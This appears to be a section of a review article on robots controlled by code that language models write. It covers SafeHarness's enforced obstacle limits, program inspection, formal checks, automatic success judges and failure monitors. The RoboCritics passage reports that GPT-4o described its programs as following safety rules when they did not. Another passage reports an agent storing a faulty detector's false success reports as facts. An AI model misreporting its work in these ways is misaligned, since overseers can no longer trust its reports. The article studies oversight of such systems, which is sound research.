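A program is most clearly worthwhile when a model call takes longer than the time between the corrections a movement needs, because direct control then can't keep up. On the obstacle course, each call took almost 40 seconds and covered 0.12 seconds of motion. A program can keep up even if the model is slow to write it. In a piano test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that sent commands to two robot hands every 0.05 seconds. After 34 minutes and 33 attempts, the program played "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with an accuracy score of 0.90 out of 1, about the same as a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

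Repetition is the second case. Suppose developing a program costs D, running it costs p per attempt, and having a model decide during each attempt costs c. If both methods are equally reliable, the program is cheaper after n attempts when

D + np < nc, or n > D / (c − p).

PyRUA-Lean's RoboDojo attempts cost about $2.40 each, so a program that cost $240 to develop and almost nothing to run would pay for itself after about 100 attempts. For a single attempt, writing a program may save nothing. In the URAI test, GPT-6 Astra used about as many tokens to write a program in advance as to decide what to do after each call, and the program succeeded less than half as often. Reusing a program can reduce the tokens needed for later attempts. When URAI put a block into a bowl on a real robot, the first attempt took 731 output tokens and produced a script. The next two attempts reused the script and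 took 182 and 417 tokens.

But the next task has to be similar enough. The piano program scored 0.90 on a C major scale it had never played, but 0.56 on a D major scale and 0.68 when "Twinkle" was moved up two semitones. An agent that expects such changes has to include them in development, which raises D.

The third case is exact calculation, provided the robot can measure what the calculation needs. After the robot dropped a pot in one PyRUA-Lean attempt, the agent's code fitted a plane to the lid, worked out how to turn the pot upright, and set its base over the burner. The agent that made single calls also dropped the pot and did not recover. But PyRUA-Lean never succeeded at pressing buttons a given number of times, where its feedback did not show whether a press had registered. Direct control succeeded at this in 5 of 10 attempts in one small test, and the best trained policy succeeded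 in 96%.

Some movements are also hard to calculate even when the robot can see everything involved. GPT-6 Astra built RoboDojo's tower in 2% of attempts, whether it wrote code or controlled the robot directly, while the best trained policy had reached 83.3% by October.

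## What can be checked in a robot program

A robot can complete its task and still knock something over, which a success rate does not show. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured both task success and whether the robot disturbed an obstacle, using SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with one extra object, such as a wine bottle or a mug, that the robot must not touch. This obstacle stands next to the target or on the robot's natural path, and it counts as disturbed if it ever moves more than 1 mm.

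Without SafeHarness, coding agents often disturbed the obstacle, although their prompt included an instruction not to touch it and they mentioned it in their written reasoning. An agent based on GPT-5.5 did so in 56% of episodes, and one based on GPT-6 Astra in 66%. With SafeHarness, these figures fell to 13% and 8%.

### How SafeHarness limits motion

SafeHarness divides a task into phases, each with a route through free space that ends in a contact, such as a grasp. A neural network outlines the target and the obstacle in the camera image, and the agent proposes a route as a series of points. Ordinary software outside the language model rejects any route that would bring the gripper, or an object in it, within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The arm stays still until a route passes this check. The software checks each movement again before the arm makes it, and if the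 arm gets stuck more than 3 cm short of a point, the agent plans a new route from there.

Contact needs a different rule because the gripper has to come close to the target. If the gripper would end up within 2 cm of the obstacle, it approaches the target from the side farthest from the obstacle. If no side is clear, it turns so that its fingers do not open towards the obstacle. A neural network, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes over for the last 3 cm.

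With GPT-6 Astra, the route check alone raised the share of episodes in which the obstacle was left undisturbed from 34.4% to 80.0%. The contact rule alone raised it to 49.4%, and the two together raised it to 91.9%.

### Readable steps or enforced limits?

The safety could have come from the agent's readable steps or from the limits that the software enforces. AEGIS helps to separate these two explanations because it involves no readable program. It is a safety layer for the VLA π0.5 that alters movement commands to keep the arm away from the obstacle. The table gives percentages of episodes.

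| System | Readable steps | Enforced limit | Obstacle undisturbed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | No | 17.1 | 57.8 |
| AEGIS with π0.5 | No | Yes | 68.9 | 67.5 |
| Agent, GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | 43.8 | 56.2 |
| Agent, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | No | 34.4 | 50.0 |
| SafeHarness, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SafeHarness, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | 91.9 | 81.2 |

Enforcing a limit added 52 percentage points for π0.5, 43 for GPT-5.5 and 58 for GPT-6 Astra, so most of the safety came from the limit. The agent contributed by finding another route. AEGIS can block a dangerous movement but cannot propose a better route, and it completed 46.3% of the tasks with several steps, compared with 54.3% for π0.5 alone. The percentages for π0.5 and AEGIS do not fit the ten attempts per task that SafeHarness had, so they probably come from a separate test, but the differences are too large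 for this to matter much.

An agent can also avoid the obstacle by failing before reaching it, so the share of episodes that were both successful and safe is more informative than safety alone. Giving GPT-6 Astra stored skills and a vision-language-action model lowered this share from 30.9% to 18.8%. The skills came from scenes without obstacles, and the agent replayed them without adapting them. SafeHarness then raised the share to 78.1%.

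In 40 attempts per system on a real robot arm, SafeHarness with GPT-5.5 left the obstacles undisturbed 82.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for GPT-5.5 without SafeHarness and 17.5% for π0.5.

Nobody reviewed the agents' steps before the arm moved, so the study does not show whether a human reviewer would have prevented the collisions. But the limit itself is readable, so an inspector can see the 12 cm and 5 cm margins and change them.

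### What reading a program settles

A short program that Fu and colleagues published shows how much a reader can find out in advance. CaP-Agent0 wrote it after trying to pick up a red cube in simulation. Condensed, with shortened names, it looks like this:

```python
masks = segment("red cube")
lifted = bool(masks) and mean_height(best(masks)) > 0.15
if not lifted:
    open_gripper()
    move_to(home)
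    masks = segment("red cube")
    if masks:
        grasps, scores = plan_grasp(best(masks))
        if len(grasps) > 0:
            grasp = grasps[argmax(scores)]
            move_to(grasp + up(0.10))
            move_to(grasp)
            close_gripper()
            move_to(grasp + up(0.25))
```

The target is whatever the `segment` network rates most likely to be a red cube, however low its score. A reader can see the order of actions and that the program allows one retry. The program sets no limit on speed or force, and does not check the path for obstacles or whether the second grasp worked. CaP-Agent0 could check the second grasp on its next turn, but a frozen program would end without checking it.

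Reading the program also reveals that it can drop a cube by mistake. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of a cube it is holding, `segment` finds nothing and the program opens the gripper. According to a comment in the original code, the arm moves to its home position to get an unblocked view, but it does this only after the gripper has opened. Looking again before opening the gripper would reduce the risk.

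### What reading leaves open

A reader cannot tell from the code whether `segment` will find the right object or whether 0.15 m is a sensible threshold. According to a comment, the threshold assumes that the table is at a height of about 0 and the cube is about 5 cm in size, but someone would have to measure the table's height to check this. In a log from another task in the same simulator, a cube's height is −0.09 m. If the coordinates are the same here, lifting the cube by 25 cm brings it to 0.16 m, only 1 cm above the threshold.

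The primitives that a program calls also need checking. According to its documentation, `plan_grasp` does not correct for the length of the gripper, but its code shifts every grasp by 12 cm. High-level functions hide even more. *MobiAgent* (2026) explains that CaP-X's `sample_grasp_pose` switches to simple geometric rules if its grasping network proposes nothing.

The outcome of the gripper's contact with the cube is also unknown. `close_gripper` runs for 30 simulation steps and returns nothing, so the program cannot use it to check whether the fingers are holding the cube.

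Some hazards don't appear in any single line. Sun and Zhang (2026) point out in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* that individually harmless calls can add up to a harmful action, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth.

Longer programs are harder to check. *RHO* describes its multi-file programs as interpretable, and any single function in them may well be. But checking how the files work together takes much longer than reading fourteen lines of code.

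A reader can learn less about a robot's movements from a reward function than from a controller, because the movements depend on the trained policy. In BIRD, a comparison of reward-writing methods by Li and colleagues, nine walking and crawling policies earned more than 75% of a reference reward, but human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural.

### Testing the order of events

Software can check some properties of a program more thoroughly than a reader can. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboEval, which runs each program in a simple simulator from several starting situations and checks whether the recorded actions follow rules about their order.

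One task is to go to Alice's office, ask whether she would like lunch, and tell her to meet in the lobby if she agrees. Let g mean that the robot goes to the office, a that it asks about lunch, and s that it tells her to meet. In temporal logic, F means "at some point from now on", G means "always from now on", and ¬ means "not". In simplified form, the rules are

Alice says yes: F(g ∧ F(a ∧ F s))

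Alice says no: F(g ∧ F(a ∧ G ¬s)).

A program that invites Alice regardless of her answer passes the first rule but fails the second. Checking only the final result can miss such errors. For example, a program asked to count the conference rooms that have no markers might report the right number without visiting every room.

The models in this test date from 2023. Their most common failure was in returning the robot to its starting point. Many tasks ended with an instruction to come back and report, but the programs often did not record where the robot had started. They therefore had no way to send it back, and some sent it to an invented location. This error did not occur when the instruction named the place to return to.

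RoboEval's simulator cannot test grasping or perception, and people have to write the rules for every task.

### Solver checks and missing information

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, had the language model write the specification as well. In their system, NeSyRo, a solver checks whether the program satisfies the specification and returns any violations to the model. The system then examines each action in the program separately and computes

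confidence = C × L.

C is a language model's estimate of whether the action will work. L is 1 if a planner finds that the action is possible given what the robot knows, and 0 if not. If the confidence is too low, the model writes a small program to gather the missing information, such as whether a drawer is locked. That program goes through the same checks before it runs.

On a real robot arm with incomplete information, Code as Policies made 53 irreversible mistakes. Adding CodeSift, which has a language model review code without running it, reduced the number to 29, but the success rate stayed at 10.6%. NeSyRo made 7 such mistakes and succeeded in 57.5% of attempts.

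Gathering information seems to have mattered more than the solver, which can confirm that a program is consistent with its specification but not that a drawer is unlocked. In simulations with missing information, average success over the four groups of tasks was about 23% for Code as Policies, 25% for a version with a solver check but no information gathering, and 63% for NeSyRo.

NeSyRo also depends on people to describe in advance what each action requires and what it changes. If the model misunderstands the instruction, the program and the specification can share the same error. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. A planner could solve 94.4% of the resulting problems, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original descriptions.

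With a correct specification, formal checks are good at detecting impossible requests. In another study that Li and colleagues describe, a four-legged robot was given 52 navigation commands, 12 of them impossible. A system that translated the commands into temporal logic refused all 12. Code as Policies behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 and did not explicitly recognise the impossible ones, though it handled reworded commands better than the first system.

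### Locating a failure afterwards

A record of each call in the program, such as ASPIRE's traces, narrows the search for a fault, although a call may fail because of an earlier error.

Li and colleagues ran a controlled test of how to organise these records. Claude Opus 5 revised programs for five simulated tasks, using different kinds of report. The revised programs succeeded in 52% of attempts on new layouts when the reports were organised by the program's skills, 36% when they described each robot movement, and 25% when there was one per episode. Dividing a program into skills therefore helped the model use the evidence.

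A repair can work without a correct diagnosis, though. In another study in the survey, a smaller model that received standard advice after each failure recovered from 85.3% of its failures within five tries. It recovered from 86.1% when the advice was meant for a different kind of failure, and from 68.3% when it retried without advice. Each retry started from a reset scene, which a real robot would rarely have.

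Sometimes the trace does not show why a program failed. In Fly-by-Code, a system for simulated flying robots with arms, the agent could write a diagnostic program that moved the camera or touched an object to test a suspected cause. With these diagnostics, the agent succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 48.3% using traces alone. It wrongly declared a task complete in 5 of 60 trials, compared with 25 when it had only basic feedback.

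### How reliable are automatic judges?

A complete trace still does not show whether the robot succeeded. In simulation, a few lines of code usually decide this from exact object positions, and that code can be wrong too. Li and colleagues cite an audit of seven benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One benchmark counted a bottle as in the bin when the robot had knocked it off the table.

On a real robot, a vision-language model often judges from a video whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

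Suppose a judge classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and a new program succeeds in one attempt out of ten. In 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 77 of the 100 successes and 207 of the 900 failures. If an agent keeps every attempt the judge accepts, about 73% of those it keeps will be failures.

The judges did best when success depended on which object had moved, and worst when it depended on physical contact. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that is fully in. One model's reasoning suggested that it tended to read unclear evidence as success. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general model. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best judge's score by only 2.3 points. The thirteen models do not include the strongest of late 2026,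 which may do better. Navasardyan and colleagues also used only images, though several of their sources contain force or sound recordings that might settle the difficult cases.

Li and colleagues describe an agent that relied on a faulty detector. The agent built the detector to check whether objects had been placed and calibrated it on sixteen episodes. The detector reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent stored these reports in its memory as facts, and the run scored 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up.

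### Do people check the programs?

*A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) notes that users often have to check robot programs themselves, even when software wrote them. Few studies have tested how well people check programs written by language models.

Kim, White and colleagues (*RoboCritics*, 2026) asked 18 people to program a robot arm by chatting with GPT-4o. All of them could read the code and watch a simulation. Half also had five automatic critics, which checked the simulated motion for problems such as collisions, excessive speed and places where a hand could get trapped. They could press a button to send a problem the critics found to GPT-4o to fix.

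On a ten-point scale, the programs made with critics scored higher than those made without them on the first task (6.8 to 5.6) and the second (6.7 to 5.4). The difference on the third task (5.6 to 3.9) was not statistically significant. The same five critics produced the scores, so one group had feedback on exactly what the test measured. The result shows that people and GPT-4o could act on this feedback, but it does not show that the programs were safer in ways the critics did not cover.

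People did not always study the code, even when it was available. One participant admitted to being lazy and pressing the repair buttons until the problem went away. Others wanted more control than the buttons gave them. Some automatic repairs were so cautious that the robot could no longer do its task.

Kim and colleagues also tried putting the critics' rules in GPT-4o's prompt instead of checking the motion. GPT-4o often described its programs as following the rules even when the simulated arm moved too fast or hit something. Average quality was 6.3, compared with 7.7 with the external critics, although they also led to more revisions. This agrees with the SafeHarness result that stating a limit in a prompt is much weaker than enforcing it.

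Professional programmers don't necessarily benefit from coding agents. Li and colleagues cite a company where four engineers finished 4 of 21 robot programming tasks in time with a coding agent and 14 of 21 without it. When using the agent, the engineers missed the visual feedback of their usual simulation tool.

None of these studies planted known faults in robot programs and counted how many of the faults people found by reading the code. It is therefore plausible that readable code helps a human inspector, but the benefit is largely unmeasured.

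### What can be checked in a neural network

Neural policies can be inspected to some extent. VIPER, a method from 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and it can be simple enough for software to prove properties of it. For a toy version of Pong, software proved that the tree never loses. This works when a few numbers describe the state, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, and a tree that imitated it well would probably be too large to read or verify.

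For VLAs, recent work mostly looks for warning signs inside the network, and Navasardyan and colleagues describe several examples. SAFE (2025) uses a VLA's internal activity during an attempt to estimate whether the attempt is failing, including on tasks it was not trained on. GUARD (2026) removes parts of the stored image and instruction information to measure how much the chosen action depends on them. Many of these monitors need only successful attempts for calibration, and they can stop the robot before it finishes, whereas the judges in *FailBench* are given only completed attempts.

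A warning of this kind does not identify a faulty step that an engineer could edit. Each monitor also works with only one network, and monitors that use the network's internal activity become less accurate when there is clutter, new lighting, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions. SAFECAST (2026) recovers some of the lost accuracy by training on deliberately altered examples.

False alarms further limit the use of monitors, because each one interrupts an attempt that might have succeeded. In a simulated study that Li and colleagues cite, even a monitor that caught every failure instantly did more harm than good once false alarms exceeded 2% to 3% of cases, because of the unnecessary resets. A real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than never intervening.
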